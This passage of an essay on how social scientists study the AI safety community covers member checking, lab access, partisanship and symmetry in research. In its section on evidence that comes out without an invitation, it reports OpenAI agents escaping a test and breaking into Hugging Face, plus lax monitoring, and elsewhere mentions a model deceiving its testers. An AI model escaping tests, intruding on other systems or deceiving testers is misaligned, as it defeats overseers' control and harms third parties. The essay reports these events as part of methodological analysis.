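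Some members stay silent on purpose. In the comments on *A letter to the Bulletin of Atomic Scientists*, one person thanked Halstead for writing it but downvoted it, because discussing Torres took up time and emotional energy for little reward. The same person advised the typical effective altruist not to read Torres's criticisms at all. Another strongly agreed with the letter but strongly downvoted it to make it less prominent. Researchers who treat votes on posts as a measure of agreement would wrongly count both people as disagreeing with the letter.

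### Asking people before publication

A social scientist can get some of the benefit of a rebuttal earlier, and in a more useful form, through respondent validation. She shows participants a draft or a finding and records whether they accept it. (Researchers also call this member checking.)

*The Seeker's Game* is a helpful example because it reports its process in some detail. Its author formally interviewed fewer than ten people, talked casually with about 30, and based the stories on around ten of them. The author turned notes into write-ups, disguised the people, and condensed each write-up into a short story. When participants checked the drafts, some sent detailed corrections over several rounds and others said very little, but all agreed to the final text. The 23 stories appeared with these labels months after the conversations.

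| Endorsement at publication | Stories | One of them |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthened | 3 | "Othello" suspects that a friend's work at an AI company could be catastrophic, but doesn't press the point. |
| Unchanged | 11 | "Brutus" minds not getting invited to parties and distrusts his own interest in prestige. |
| Weakened | 6 | "Taurus" hides his doubts about Anthropic from friends who work there. |
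| Withdrawn | 3 | "Brabantio" avoids AI policy because giving an opinion feels like declaring loyalty to a whole set of ideas. |

Within months, participants had weakened or withdrawn their endorsement of nine of the 23 stories, so a study that reported only the original interviews would have made these opinions look more settled than they were. The nine included five of the six stories about people censoring themselves at work, but only four of the other 17. Perhaps participants' jobs had improved, or perhaps they became nervous when they saw remarks about employers in print. Taurus, for one, thought he might apply to Anthropic. The stories came from only about ten people, so one or two anxious participants could also account for much of the pattern. Asking everyone for a sentence on why they had changed their minds would have made the labels far more informative.

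"Ulysses" did give a reason. He had overheard a senior member of the community at a party discussing tricks for gaining status, and by publication he no longer thought the incident was representative, though he did not deny that it happened. A reader of the collection listed his story among seven that resembled things the reader had seen, experienced or wondered about. Ulysses is the best source on what he heard, but he has no special authority on how often such conversations take place, and the reader's comment is weak evidence against his later view.

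Participants' acceptance of an account can be as misleading as their denial. *The Seeker's Game* filled some gaps with interpretation, relied on participants to object, and acknowledges that this may have anchored their answers. Someone who skims a well-written story about herself may approve it because it sounds plausible, and people will accept flattering mistakes more readily than unflattering truths. A stricter method would be to show participants two versions, one containing a plausible mistake, and see whether they pick the right one.

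Every participant had to approve the final text, so any of them could have kept a story out, and the collection doesn't report whether anyone did. This was fair for private confessions from junior people in a small community. It would ruin a study of how a powerful foundation spends its money, because the foundation could remove whatever embarrassed it. Participants should be able to correct facts and protect personal information, and powerful organisations should be able to put their objections on record, but this doesn't require letting them delete the analysis. If people withdraw material, the social scientist can report how much they withdrew and what kind, as long as that doesn't identify them.

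In the invented study of grants, the foundation's director might read the draft and insist that staff had known 12 of the grant holders, not 28. The social scientist should ask for evidence and correct the number if he is right. If he objects instead that the field is small and the finding is unfair, she should print his objection and check whether applicants the staff didn't know got grants as often when their proposals were equally good. She should keep the finding unless they did.

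## How do social scientists get into laboratories, funders and private events?

In the hypothetical study of grants, the social scientist could find out whom a foundation had rejected and whom its staff knew. Real foundations often publish the grants they make but rarely the applications they reject, and AI companies publish little about the arguments that precede a model's release. To learn about these things, she has to persuade someone to let her in or rely on people who have left and documents that have become public.

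### Studying up

In 1972 the Berkeley anthropologist Laura Nader urged her colleagues to "study up", meaning to research people with more power, money or status than themselves. Anthropologists knew a great deal about the poor and the colonised but little about banks, law firms and government agencies. Nader thought this made for bad science, since people in those institutions make many of the decisions that shape poor people's lives. She also thought citizens of a democracy needed to know how such institutions worked. The journalist Jasmine Sun makes a similar case about AI. She told the podcast host Qureshi that because so few people can build the most advanced systems, their personal beliefs may affect the whole of civilisation.

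Nader expected her colleagues to object that powerful people are busy, live in many places and don't want to be studied. She replied that anthropologists had worked among unwelcoming people before, and that they could use interviews and documents when they could not live among the people they studied.

Rubinstein (1998), in *Methodological Challenges in the Ethnographic Study of Multilateral Peacekeeping*, quotes a suggestion by Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studied nuclear weapons designers. Gusterson suggested that anthropologists who study powerful people and institutions may have to "abandon, or at least subordinate" participant observation, their discipline's defining method. His alternative was "polymorphous engagement", in which the anthropologist meets people in many places, sometimes online, and draws on interviews, newspapers, official documents and social events outside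 the office.

Gusterson's own fieldwork shows what this can achieve. According to MIT News, he moved to Livermore in 1987, three years after a debate with one of the laboratory's scientists had impressed him. He stayed for two and a half years, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), and learned how people become bomb designers and live with secrecy. He could learn this from housemates and churchgoers, but they could not tell him what designers said to one another in classified meetings.

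The same limit applies to AI companies. A social scientist who meets safety staff only at home and at parties can learn how they justify working for a company whose products frighten them, but not whether a safety team's test results have ever delayed a launch, because that depends on what happened in meetings she did not attend.

Not everyone in the AI safety community has more power than the social scientists who study it. A professor has a more secure job than a beginner living on a six-month grant, and should be more careful when interviewing the beginner than when interviewing the head of a foundation.

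### What keeps outsiders out?

A gatekeeper is someone who can admit a researcher or turn her away, and a company usually has several. The head of a safety team may like the idea of an ethnographer, but the company's lawyers may not. A gatekeeper who admits a researcher also influences what she sees, because he introduces her to people he gets on with.

Companies guard unreleased models and security measures, so a visiting social scientist will probably have to sign a confidentiality agreement. Staff have signed their own agreements and may not be sure what they can tell her. They are also short of time, and those who think their field changes every few months may not want to spend an afternoon explaining it to her.

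Private events are hard to study because organisers of conferences and summits often choose who may attend, and much of the community's conversation takes place at parties and in shared houses. Colleagues are often close friends or partners, so hosts may be glad to invite a social scientist as a guest but not want her to take notes.

If a company lets a researcher sit with its evaluations team for three months, the terms of the agreement will determine what she can publish.

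| What the company proposes | Why it is a problem | What she could ask for instead |
|---|---|---|
| Everything not already public is confidential. | This covers every observation she makes. | A list of secrets, such as model weights, security measures and unreleased results |
| The company approves the final text. | It can remove embarrassing findings. | Thirty days for the company to point out factual errors and listed secrets |
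| A manager picks the interviewees. | He may pick contented ones. | A staff list from which she draws names, without telling him who agreed |
| The company can end the visit at any time. | She may avoid awkward questions in order to stay. | The right to keep her notes and to report that the visit ended early |

The researcher may not get all of this. If she publishes the terms she accepted, readers can at least judge what the company could withhold from them.

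### Working for access

Wright (2022), in *Critical Ethnography in National Security Institutions*, is unusually frank about how she gained access. She studied how gender, race and class affect discussions of national security in the British government. Officials let her watch them work, and in return she advised them on policy without pay. Over 14 months she carried out 60 interviews and observed for 182 hours, which is only about 23 eight-hour days. She calls her study "ethnographically influenced" rather than an ethnography. Employees see far more, but their contracts may forbid them to publish what they observe.

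The bargain affected her evidence. Nobody invited her to the highest-level meetings, so she saw little of how senior civil servants dealt with one another. In some meetings officials asked her to leave out details that were merely awkward, such as the names of countries. When one participant suggested that "arms trade" might sound hostile, she began to say "defence exports". She admits that the stress of fitting in sometimes stopped her from asking sensitive questions.

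Some of these restrictions were informative. At a counterterrorism meeting, officials thought their criticisms of other countries' operations were too sensitive for her notes, but nobody minded her recording their tough talk about "chasing bad guys". This showed her which kinds of speech they considered normal. She also added wording about human rights to draft policies, and when officials removed it, she learned some unwritten rules by discussing why with them. By then, however, she was helping to write the policies she was studying.

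Wright found consent difficult too. She had an information sheet, but many officials did not want to read it, and the people in one meeting told her to use "common sense" about what to write down. She wrote a livelier blog post about the project, hoping more of them would read it. Staff at an AI company in the week before a launch would probably be just as impatient.

Freedom of information laws give outsiders a right to request documents from British government departments, although national security exemptions defeat many requests. Outsiders have no similar right to documents from an AI company or a private foundation, so a social scientist who loses access to one has fewer other ways to study it.

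Other organisations that use or build AI have let researchers in. A conference panel convened by Aradau, Blanke and Pelizza includes a doctoral project on a multinational financial company that let the student read its documents and interview the people behind two AI applications. Another paper on the panel, about pornographic material in training data, warns that to get inside information, researchers may have to ally themselves with projects whose aims they reject. A sociologist studying an AI safety organisation could face the same dilemma. The organisation might welcome her help in designing interviews, and her work might then improve a report that she thinks misleads the public.

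### Interviews across four cities

*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) combines three studies that began separately, on tropical diseases, lab-grown meat, and the movements around AI safety. For the AI safety study, Taillandier interviewed 46 people in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London between 2016 and 2021, before ChatGPT made the subject famous. They came from effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and transhumanism, so not all of them were AI safety researchers. She later did 15 more interviews specifically about AI safety.

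The article lists ethnographic observation as a method only for its research on meat. Its account of AI safety comes from interviews and texts, and one of its main episodes shows both the uses and the limits of these sources. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. By 2015 Open Philanthropy, the funder he went on to lead, had changed its mind about both the institute and the cause. It had carried out what it called a "shallow investigation", which consisted of informal discussions with researchers and investors.

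Taillandier and colleagues base this account on Karnofsky's published explanations, which are unusually detailed and in which he admits he misjudged the cause. But he wrote them for publication, and readers can't tell from them which conversations persuaded him or who might have objected. An observer at the discussions could have recorded both.

The interviews also include remarks that people were less likely to publish under their own names. A researcher at Open Philanthropy described tension between effective altruism's leaders, who had turned towards existential risk, and the rest of the movement. A fellow of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute hoped that the new priorities were not "the fad of a weird longtermist cult". Karnofsky's essays alone would not show that people this close to the leadership had such worries.

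The article names its funders and the bodies that gave ethical approval. It explains that the study of tropical diseases recruited interviewees by snowballing, which means asking each one to suggest others, but it doesn't explain how Taillandier recruited hers or how many people refused. Fifteen interviews from 18 requests would be much better evidence about the community than 15 from 150. When the article appeared, she was based at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, an organisation included in the 2025 headcount of the field. Such a post may make introductions easier, but some of the people she writes about may also be her colleagues.

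### Inside a laboratory

Spencer Kaplan, a doctoral student in anthropology at Yale, has got further inside. According to Social Media Collective's *Introducing our 2026 Interns!* (2026), he has spent time in an AI safety laboratory and in a startup that makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). He is now writing an ethnography of AI researchers and engineers in the Bay Area, which asks how they live and work with machines they built but struggle to understand. The National Science Foundation and the Wenner-Gren Foundation, which supports anthropology, have funded him. He had previously worked at an AI startup and, before that, as a consultant to investment banks and other companies. This experience probably helped him get in, but it may also have made some things seem ordinary to him that would have surprised another anthropologist.

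Kaplan also introduced himself on LessWrong, where he said he was studying AI safety for his doctorate and asked for thoughts and leads. Members could then look him up before agreeing to talk. People who disliked the idea of an anthropologist could also avoid him, and he may never learn how many did.

The notice about his work names neither organisation and gives no terms of access, such as how long he stayed or whether anyone could review his drafts. Readers of the finished ethnography will need these details. A laboratory that admits an anthropologist is probably more relaxed about outsiders than one that refuses, so what he saw may not hold for the most secretive companies.

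### Conferences and parties

According to his Aarhus University staff page, Santtu Räisänen studies people in Brussels, Silicon Valley and Cambridge who are concerned with technological ends of the world. Comparing these places is useful because community members in Brussels deal with regulators, while many in Silicon Valley work for the companies being regulated. If people in all three places give the same account of AI risk, their employers' interests probably don't fully explain it.

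Räisänen was due to give a talk called "Gatecrashers and Suspicions at the AI Safety Conference" at the University of Copenhagen's *1st Workshop on Critical AI Safety* (2026), a meeting for scholars who map and criticise the field. Of the 17 talks on the programme, excluding keynotes, only his has a title that mentions a gathering of the people studied. Most of the other titles suggest work on concepts, politics or texts, though titles are weak evidence of method. The programme has no summary of his talk, so it is unclear from the programme who the gatecrashers were, or whether Räisänen was one of them.

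A social scientist would learn more by applying openly to attend events and recording the responses than by walking in uninvited. If she walked in uninvited, she would see people who had not prepared for her, but nobody there would have agreed to take part, and organisers who found out might turn away the next scholar who asked. If she applies openly and three conferences admit her, one refuses, and one admits her on condition that she doesn't take notes, those responses are evidence about which parts of the community worry about outsiders, and she can publish them without having deceived anyone. If people are suspicious of her, she can also ask whether they have had a bad experience with journalists, critics or rival companies.

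Jasmine Sun, who calls her reporting an "anthropology of disruption", goes to parties and conferences. She also asks researchers at leading AI companies, including friends, acquaintances and strangers, for an hour of their time off the record. She describes general patterns from these conversations without naming anyone, although reporters often use "off the record" to mean that they won't publish what someone tells them. She has also spoken to people under the Chatham House rule, which lets listeners repeat a remark but not reveal who made it.

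The journalist asked her interviewees what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, and almost everyone had none to give. They expected AI to destroy a lot of jobs. Asking everyone the same open question is good practice, and people probably answered more frankly because they trusted her not to name them. But "almost everyone" could mean nine people out of ten or 45 out of 50, and any friends among them may share her worries. A sociologist could also promise anonymity and still report how many people she asked, how many refused, how many were friends, and how many gave each answer.

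Sun also met a man at a conference workshop who feared that "the monkeys", meaning people, would still be in charge after AI surpassed us. She counts him among the influential people in AI who don't much mind whether humans stay in control, though she doesn't think the view is common at the companies. His remark shows that at least one person holds the view, but readers can't know his name or job, so they have to take her word for how influential he is.

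### Evidence that comes out without an invitation

Interviews with staff may not reveal how they behave at work. *Institutional Obstacles to Ethnographic Observation in Engineering Industry* cites the sociologist Howard Becker's classic comparison of interviewing with taking part in people's daily lives, and notes that social scientists have stressed direct observation for more than half a century. When a company won't allow observation, social scientists have to use other sources, each with its own gaps.

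| Source | Who controls disclosure | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Former employees | The speaker, within the limits of any agreement with the company | People who stayed, and people who left quietly |
| Court records | The parties' lawyers, and judges who can seal documents | People whose work never became part of a lawsuit |
| Leaks | The leaker and the journalist | Staff with no grievance, no press contacts or too much to lose |
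| Companies' studies of their own staff | The company | Employees who won't criticise their employer to its face, and everyone who has left |
| Outside auditors | The company, through the time and access it grants | Teams that the audit doesn't cover |

Former employees can supply facts that companies don't publish. In August 2024 Fortune (2024) quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, as saying that of roughly 30 people who had worked there on the safety of artificial general intelligence, only about 16 remained. A social scientist could check this against job histories and author lists on published papers. Kokotajlo's explanation, that people were individually giving up, is harder to check. She would have to ask those who left, some of whom may have had a better offer.

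When someone worked at a company matters as much as what job they held. Nisan Stiennon, one of the former employees who opposed OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, warned that the company might one day build technology that "could get us all killed", NBC DFW reported. He had worked there from 2018 to 2020, so he is a good witness to the early company but was mostly an informed outsider on its conduct in 2025.

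Public testimony from former staff also comes disproportionately from periods of conflict. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a pattern at technology companies in which executives lose interest in a safety or ethics team, the team runs into obstacles, and some of its idealistic members go to a reporter or sign an open letter. A social scientist can correct for this imbalance by seeking out people who left in quiet years.

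Some testimony is second-hand. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi retold Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of losing his job at OpenAI after he gave the board a memo about security. thezvi's conclusions were conditional on Aschenbrenner's statements being true. The post adds no independent evidence, so anyone who cites it should keep that condition.

Court records have the advantage that witnesses testify under oath. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public emails between its founders, and testimony from its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, about the board's attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023. But the case was about the company's structure and promises, so the lawyers had no reason to ask how the safety team divided up its work. Government investigators can demand documents too. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reports that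 California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity. Social scientists will see any documents OpenAI handed over only if the state publishes them or takes the company to court.

The inquiry followed a series of incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The New York Times later reported that two employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from members of Congress who complained that OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it answered their earlier questions. The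 newspaper presumably learned of the warnings from insiders. If so, the public learned from a leak what OpenAI had left out of its official reply, but only the part of the exchange that the insiders chose to pass on.

OpenAI also let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face incident for six days, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Critics thought METR had too little time and access, but it still had more access than any sociologist is likely to get. Investigating an incident is a narrower task, though, than studying how people at OpenAI treat safety in an ordinary week. METR is also one of the community's central organisations, so a social scientist should treat its report partly as the work of people she is studying.

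Companies can study their own employees more easily than outsiders can. In 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, and held 53 long interviews, about how AI was changing their work. But the participants were talking to their employer, which also chose the questions and decided what to publish. The results are therefore better evidence about how engineers use AI than about whether they trust their managers.

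### What OpenAI's leavers had to sign

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed, so for years some former employees could not say whether they were free to speak. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned, which could be most of what they owned.

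Altman apologised. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. It released most former employees from the promise not to criticise the company, though they still had to keep its secrets.

The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Internal Revolt Over Safety and Transparency* summarises the letter's main demand, that companies let staff take concerns to boards, regulators and the public without retaliation. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. In a letter on Senator Schatz's website, a group of senators cited Piper's report and asked OpenAI to describe its protections against retaliation and say who received whistleblowers' reports.

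The old agreements affect any study that uses interviews with former OpenAI staff. Someone who said nothing critical in 2023 may have been content or may have been protecting her savings, and she was not allowed to say which. If former employees sound more critical in interviews from 2025, the company may have got worse, or they may just have become free to talk. Interviewing the same people again, and asking what they had signed, would help separate these explanations.

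### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not give specific reasons (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team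 members*, 2026).

The three researchers answered in a four-page letter and separate posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, orally and not in writing, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to the account for recruiting, and its technical staff never acted on her request to remove that access. Balesni believed that the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. All three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

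Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly dismissed them after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. The chats were on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

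Both accounts may be partly true. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR and still have told it something he shouldn't have. OpenAI could have enforced a real rule, but more strictly against people who had annoyed it. Useful evidence would include the written rules, the surviving messages, and how the company treated employees outside the safety team who broke the same rules. Until OpenAI or a court releases such evidence, a social scientist should report both accounts without asserting that the three were leakers or whistleblowers.

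The case matters for fieldwork whichever account is right. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer quoted by Nolan, says that California generally protects whistleblowers who go to the government or complain inside their company, but not those who go to the press or to private third parties. A sociologist is a private third party, so on Bullock's reading an employee who shows her an internal document has no such protection. She should tell the employee this before the interview starts.

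Common security advice may also backfire. Researchers often suggest that interviewees use Signal and disappearing messages, but an employer that inspects an employee's phone may take disappearing messages as a sign that she had something to hide. If the reports about OpenAI are correct, using a personal phone would not help.

According to the letter, the dismissals have made current staff "afraid to speak". This is plausible, though the letter's writers have an interest in saying so. A social scientist who was already recruiting interviewees could test the claim. Suppose 12 of 40 OpenAI employees accepted her invitation in the spring and only four of another 40 did in November, while acceptances at other companies fell only from 12 to 11. That would suggest that OpenAI's staff had become more cautious, perhaps because of the dismissals or perhaps because of the subpoena, since lawyers often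 tell employees to keep quiet during an investigation. The four who accepted would probably also be unrepresentative, perhaps because they were about to leave or were too senior to worry.

Gusterson went to Russia in the mid-1990s to interview a handful of nuclear weapons scientists. In a commentary summarised in UBC Anthropology's *I was wrong when I studied Russian nuclear weapons scientists*, he admits that he didn't think through the risks to them and to himself beforehand. A social scientist who wants to interview a current employee of an AI company should first check whether she can get the same information from a former employee or a court exhibit, because the interview would put the current employee's job at risk.

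## Does taking a side in the dispute over AI risk damage the research?

A social scientist who interviews OpenAI employees usually already has an opinion about AI risk, and she may have built her career on one side of the dispute. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, reports that researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly connect with others in their own field and that links between the two fields are fragile. A sociologist trained among AI ethics scholars will probably have reviewers and friends who think AI safety gets too much attention, while one who came through effective altruism will probably have friends who think it gets too little.

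An opinion about AI risk can improve research by suggesting questions. A critic may think to ask who paid for a conference, and a sympathiser which argument changed someone's mind. The opinion damages the research when it determines whom the social scientist interviews, how much evidence she requires or what she concludes.

Suppose a critic and a sympathiser both study whether AI safety organisations hire people for agreeing with them. The critic interviews rejected applicants and the sympathiser interviews staff, so they start with different samples. The critic treats one story about a rejected sceptic as evidence of a pattern. The sympathiser wants hiring records before she believes that story, but takes a manager's word that the organisation welcomes disagreement. If the records show that sceptics get as many offers as anyone else, the critic can say that the organisation hires a few mild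 sceptics for show. If sceptics get fewer offers, the sympathiser can say they were weaker candidates. Either explanation could be right, but a researcher who would explain away any result that contradicts her belief isn't testing it.

### Explaining true and false beliefs alike

The symmetry principle, which is meant to prevent some of this, requires sociologists of science to use the same types of cause to explain true and false beliefs. It is one of the four requirements for the sociology of scientific knowledge that David Bloor set out in 1976, summarised in *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*. The others are to look for the causes of beliefs, to seek explanations for true and false beliefs alike, and to accept that all four requirements apply to sociology itself.

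Older studies of water fluoridation show what Bloor objected to. Most sociologists assumed that adding fluoride to drinking water was scientifically correct, and thought the science was enough to explain why dentists and health officials supported it. They therefore tried to explain only the opposition, which they put down to poor education, alienation or confusion.

A symmetrical study of AI risk would consider both social ties and arguments when explaining each side's views. Social scientists who trace a community member's fear of AI to the forums she reads and the people who fund her should also look at who employs and befriends a professor who dismisses that fear. Evidence can appear in both explanations, since Bloor expected other causes to work alongside social ones. The member may have been persuaded by an experiment in which a model deceived its testers, and the professor by years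 of watching AI predictions fail.

The principle is easier to accept here than for fluoridation, because nobody can yet check whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. It doesn't imply that both sides are equally likely to be right. Bloor told Briatte (2007) that the essential feature of relativism is the rejection of absolutism, which is a weaker claim than that any belief is as good as another. Freedman (2005) calls Bloor's programme purely descriptive, an attempt to explain why people hold the beliefs they do, so it would not help a minister decide whom to believe about AI.

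### What did Becker recommend?

Researchers who defend taking sides openly usually cite Howard Becker's 1967 article "Whose Side Are We On?" Becker wrote that sociologists inevitably take sides, and many readers concluded that sociologists should side with the powerless. Jerolmack and colleagues cite the article as a call to discard "the myth of value neutrality". In an essay in their collection, Jelani Ince urges ethnographers to act as witnesses, using their status to expose inequality and argue for change.

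Hammersley, in *Which side was Becker on?*, argues that readers have misunderstood Becker's article, which mainly explains when people accuse sociologists of bias. Where everyone assumes that the people in charge know best, as in a quiet prison, a sociologist gets accused of bias for taking inmates' complaints seriously. If she interviews the warden for balance, his superiors may complain that she left them out, and so may their own superiors. Where both sides have organised and publicise their views, either can accuse her. Becker separated the accusation from the question of whether it was true, and noted that tracing an argument to someone's interests doesn't prove it false.

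He also said sociologists must use their methods impartially enough that "a belief to which we are especially sympathetic could be proved untrue". He called it sentimentality to avoid a question because the answer might hurt people one likes. On this reading, a sociologist may sympathise with junior AI safety researchers who depend on one funder, but she still has to ask whether some of them lost their grants because their work was poor. In a book on partisanship in social research, Hammersley finds the case for partisanship unconvincing and defends value neutrality.

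Siding with the underdog would be hard in this dispute anyway, because both sides can claim to be the weaker party. AI safety researchers can point to companies that spend far more on building AI than on making it safe, and AI ethics scholars can point to the hundreds of millions of dollars that AI safety has received from a few donors. A social scientist who follows the popular version of Becker's advice therefore has to take a side before she can identify the underdog.

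### Even-handed studies that pleased one side

Perhaps a researcher could treat everyone equally. In *Captives of Controversy*, Scott, Richards and Martin (1990) describe what happened when they each tried this in Australia.

Brian Martin studied both sides of the fluoridation debate in the same way. He wrote to 51 people in 11 countries and got 36 replies, with similar response rates from supporters and opponents. But some opponents kept sending him articles and contacts, and no supporter did. He then interviewed 11 leading supporters and six leading opponents in Australia and sent them all a draft. Five opponents commented. Only two supporters answered, one to say he wanted nothing to do with the article and the other to ask Martin to remove his name from the list of interviewees. When Martin later wrote a book, all three opponents he approached gave him comments, compared with four of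 12 supporters.

Evelleen Richards studied the dispute over whether large doses of vitamin C help cancer patients. The chemist Linus Pauling, who believed they did, gave her an office, a photocopier and almost unsupervised use of his institute's files. The director of the National Cancer Institute was too busy to see her and sent a stand-in, who met her for an hour. A leading oncologist admired her paper's account of the social influences on the case for vitamin C, but called its similar account of conventional cancer research a diatribe.

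Pam Scott had no stake in her subject, a new laboratory's plan to import live foot-and-mouth virus, and no opinion on it when she began. Her first contact, an insider who opposed the plan, still influenced her by telling her which official documents to request. Farmers who opposed the laboratory circulated her papers, and its supporters called her partisan.

Scott and colleagues concluded that symmetrical analysis almost always helps the side with less scientific credibility, because it takes that side more seriously than people usually do. Three cases are limited evidence for "almost always", especially when they come from three colleagues who helped shape one another's accounts, though they also cite similar experiences elsewhere. In all three cases, an established scientific body defended one side.

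The dispute over AI risk has no such body, so which side a symmetrical study helps depends on who reads it and when. When most academics thought AI safety was fringe, an even-handed study would have made it look more respectable. A ministry that now takes advice from AI safety organisations might read the same study as a reason to consult their critics.

Ahmed and colleagues' study of how the AI safety field produces knowledge has been used both in a critique of the field and in a proposal to reform it. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness in AI, takes its description of the AI safety community from the study. It charges the community with deep ties to eugenics, an argument it draws mainly from Gebru and Torres. Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* uses the study to propose reforms that would make the field's claims easier to trust.

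Richards noticed that Pauling's openness did not necessarily help him, because readers could examine his motives in his private letters while his opponents' motives stayed hidden. AI safety researchers are in a similar position, since they discuss their ambitions, friendships and doubts on public forums and many of their critics do not. A study that applies the same rules to both sides may still find far more signs of social influence among AI safety researchers, because they left more written evidence of it.

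### Can a method be neutral if its effects are not?

Collins (1991), in *Captives and victims*, agreed that people in a dispute will think a neutral analyst is on the underdog's side and will draw her work into the debate, but he thought neutrality was still worth attempting. He treated it as a rule about how to do research, separate from the research's effects. His work on parapsychology had comforted parapsychologists, which didn't bother him, but he worried that it might also help charlatans. Neither effect showed that he had done the work badly. He also warned that governments like to dismiss unwelcome findings about poverty as ideology, and that sociologists make this easier when they call their own work political.

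Martin, Richards and Scott replied that a researcher isn't being neutral when she chooses to treat both sides symmetrically, knowing whom this will help. They added that funders favour methods likely to produce the answers they want, and that a plan to interview both sides can fail when one side refuses.

Collins's distinction works for the parts of a study that a social scientist controls. She can ask AI safety researchers and their critics the same questions, and a reader can check that she did. However, Martin's response rates show that a study can affect the evidence the researcher collects later. After supporters of fluoridation had seen his first draft, most of them stopped answering, so his later evidence was lopsided however careful he was. A social scientist who studies AI safety should therefore report how many people on each side she approached and how many refused, before and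 after she published anything.

Collins and his opponents at least argued about commitment in print. Looking back on the debate in *Captivity and Commitment*, Martin observes that most scholars of science he has met are highly committed to causes, methods and their own careers, but that it is unpopular to admit this formally.

### Critics, members and people in between

Shazeda Ahmed states her position openly in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, where she describes AI safety as "a pretty niche set of ideas" that has captured policymakers' imaginations. She worries that philanthropists are placing journalists who already share these ideas in major newsrooms, and that these journalists may be "laundering that ideology". She also thinks policymakers should consult experts on the social aspects of AI as much as technical experts, if not first. She is one of those social experts,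 so she has a professional interest in this advice, though it may still be good.

Ahmed's suspicion led her to trace money from donors into newsrooms, which someone who studied only forum posts would miss. Her suspicion may also affect what she finds surprising. She notes that about a fifth of the people on recent TIME lists of the 100 most influential people in AI came from AI safety, and fears that readers will mistake their views for the consensus. But the lists are based on influence, and Ahmed argues that AI safety has become influential, so their presence is to be expected. A survey of AI researchers would show how far the views of the people on the lists are from the consensus.

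*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* was meant to describe one community in detail, so it does not examine others in depth. This is a reasonable limit for a single paper, but it means the paper can't show which of that community's habits are unusual. AI ethics scholars, for example, also have their own conferences, funders and vocabulary.

The Critical AI Safety Workshop in Copenhagen also began with a stated position. The call for papers, PhilEvents' *CFP*, calls experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe "meaningless" because they vary so widely, and places the field in a white, male, Western culture at the heart of Silicon Valley. Anders Søgaard, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, received 66,000 Danish kroner (roughly $10,000) for the event. The grant summary, in the Carlsberg Foundation's *Critical AI Safety Workshop* (2026), refers to the "alleged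 risks" of AI and says the workshop will critically examine the movement's assumptions and power structures.

Some of the questions in the call are open, such as how easily individuals get funding and how the field could improve its methods. Others presuppose part of the answer, such as the question of what makes the community's recruitment "so successful". None of the questions is about how critics of AI safety recruit. A scholar who thought the community was mostly right might not have bothered to apply. Agreement among the speakers would therefore be weak evidence for the workshop's premises, just as agreement among invited guests was weak evidence in the 2026 survey of AI safety leaders.

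In *Global risks and the organised irresponsibility of artificial intelligence*, Stilgoe (2024) writes that the ideas of responsibility in AI safety and alignment are "in my view, problematic". He planned to reflect on his own role as "proponent, analyst and actor" in debates about responsible AI, and to draw on surveys of the public and experts. The surveys are a more useful safeguard than the reflection because respondents could disagree with him.

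Members who study their own movement have different advantages. Wiaterek wrote an undergraduate anthropology dissertation on what "being an EA" means to members. The work ran from August 2022 to May 2023, so it was already under way when Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed, and it records some of members' reactions at the time. An outsider who arrived a year later would have had to rely on members' memories. Wiaterek argues that effective altruism is a lifestyle movement, but does not claim that the findings apply to all of it. Wiaterek also hoped the personal stories would be "quite inspiring to other EAs". Someone who left in anger makes a less inspiring story, so it is worth checking whether the dissertation includes anyone like that.

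| Position | Easier to see | Easier to miss |
|---|---|---|
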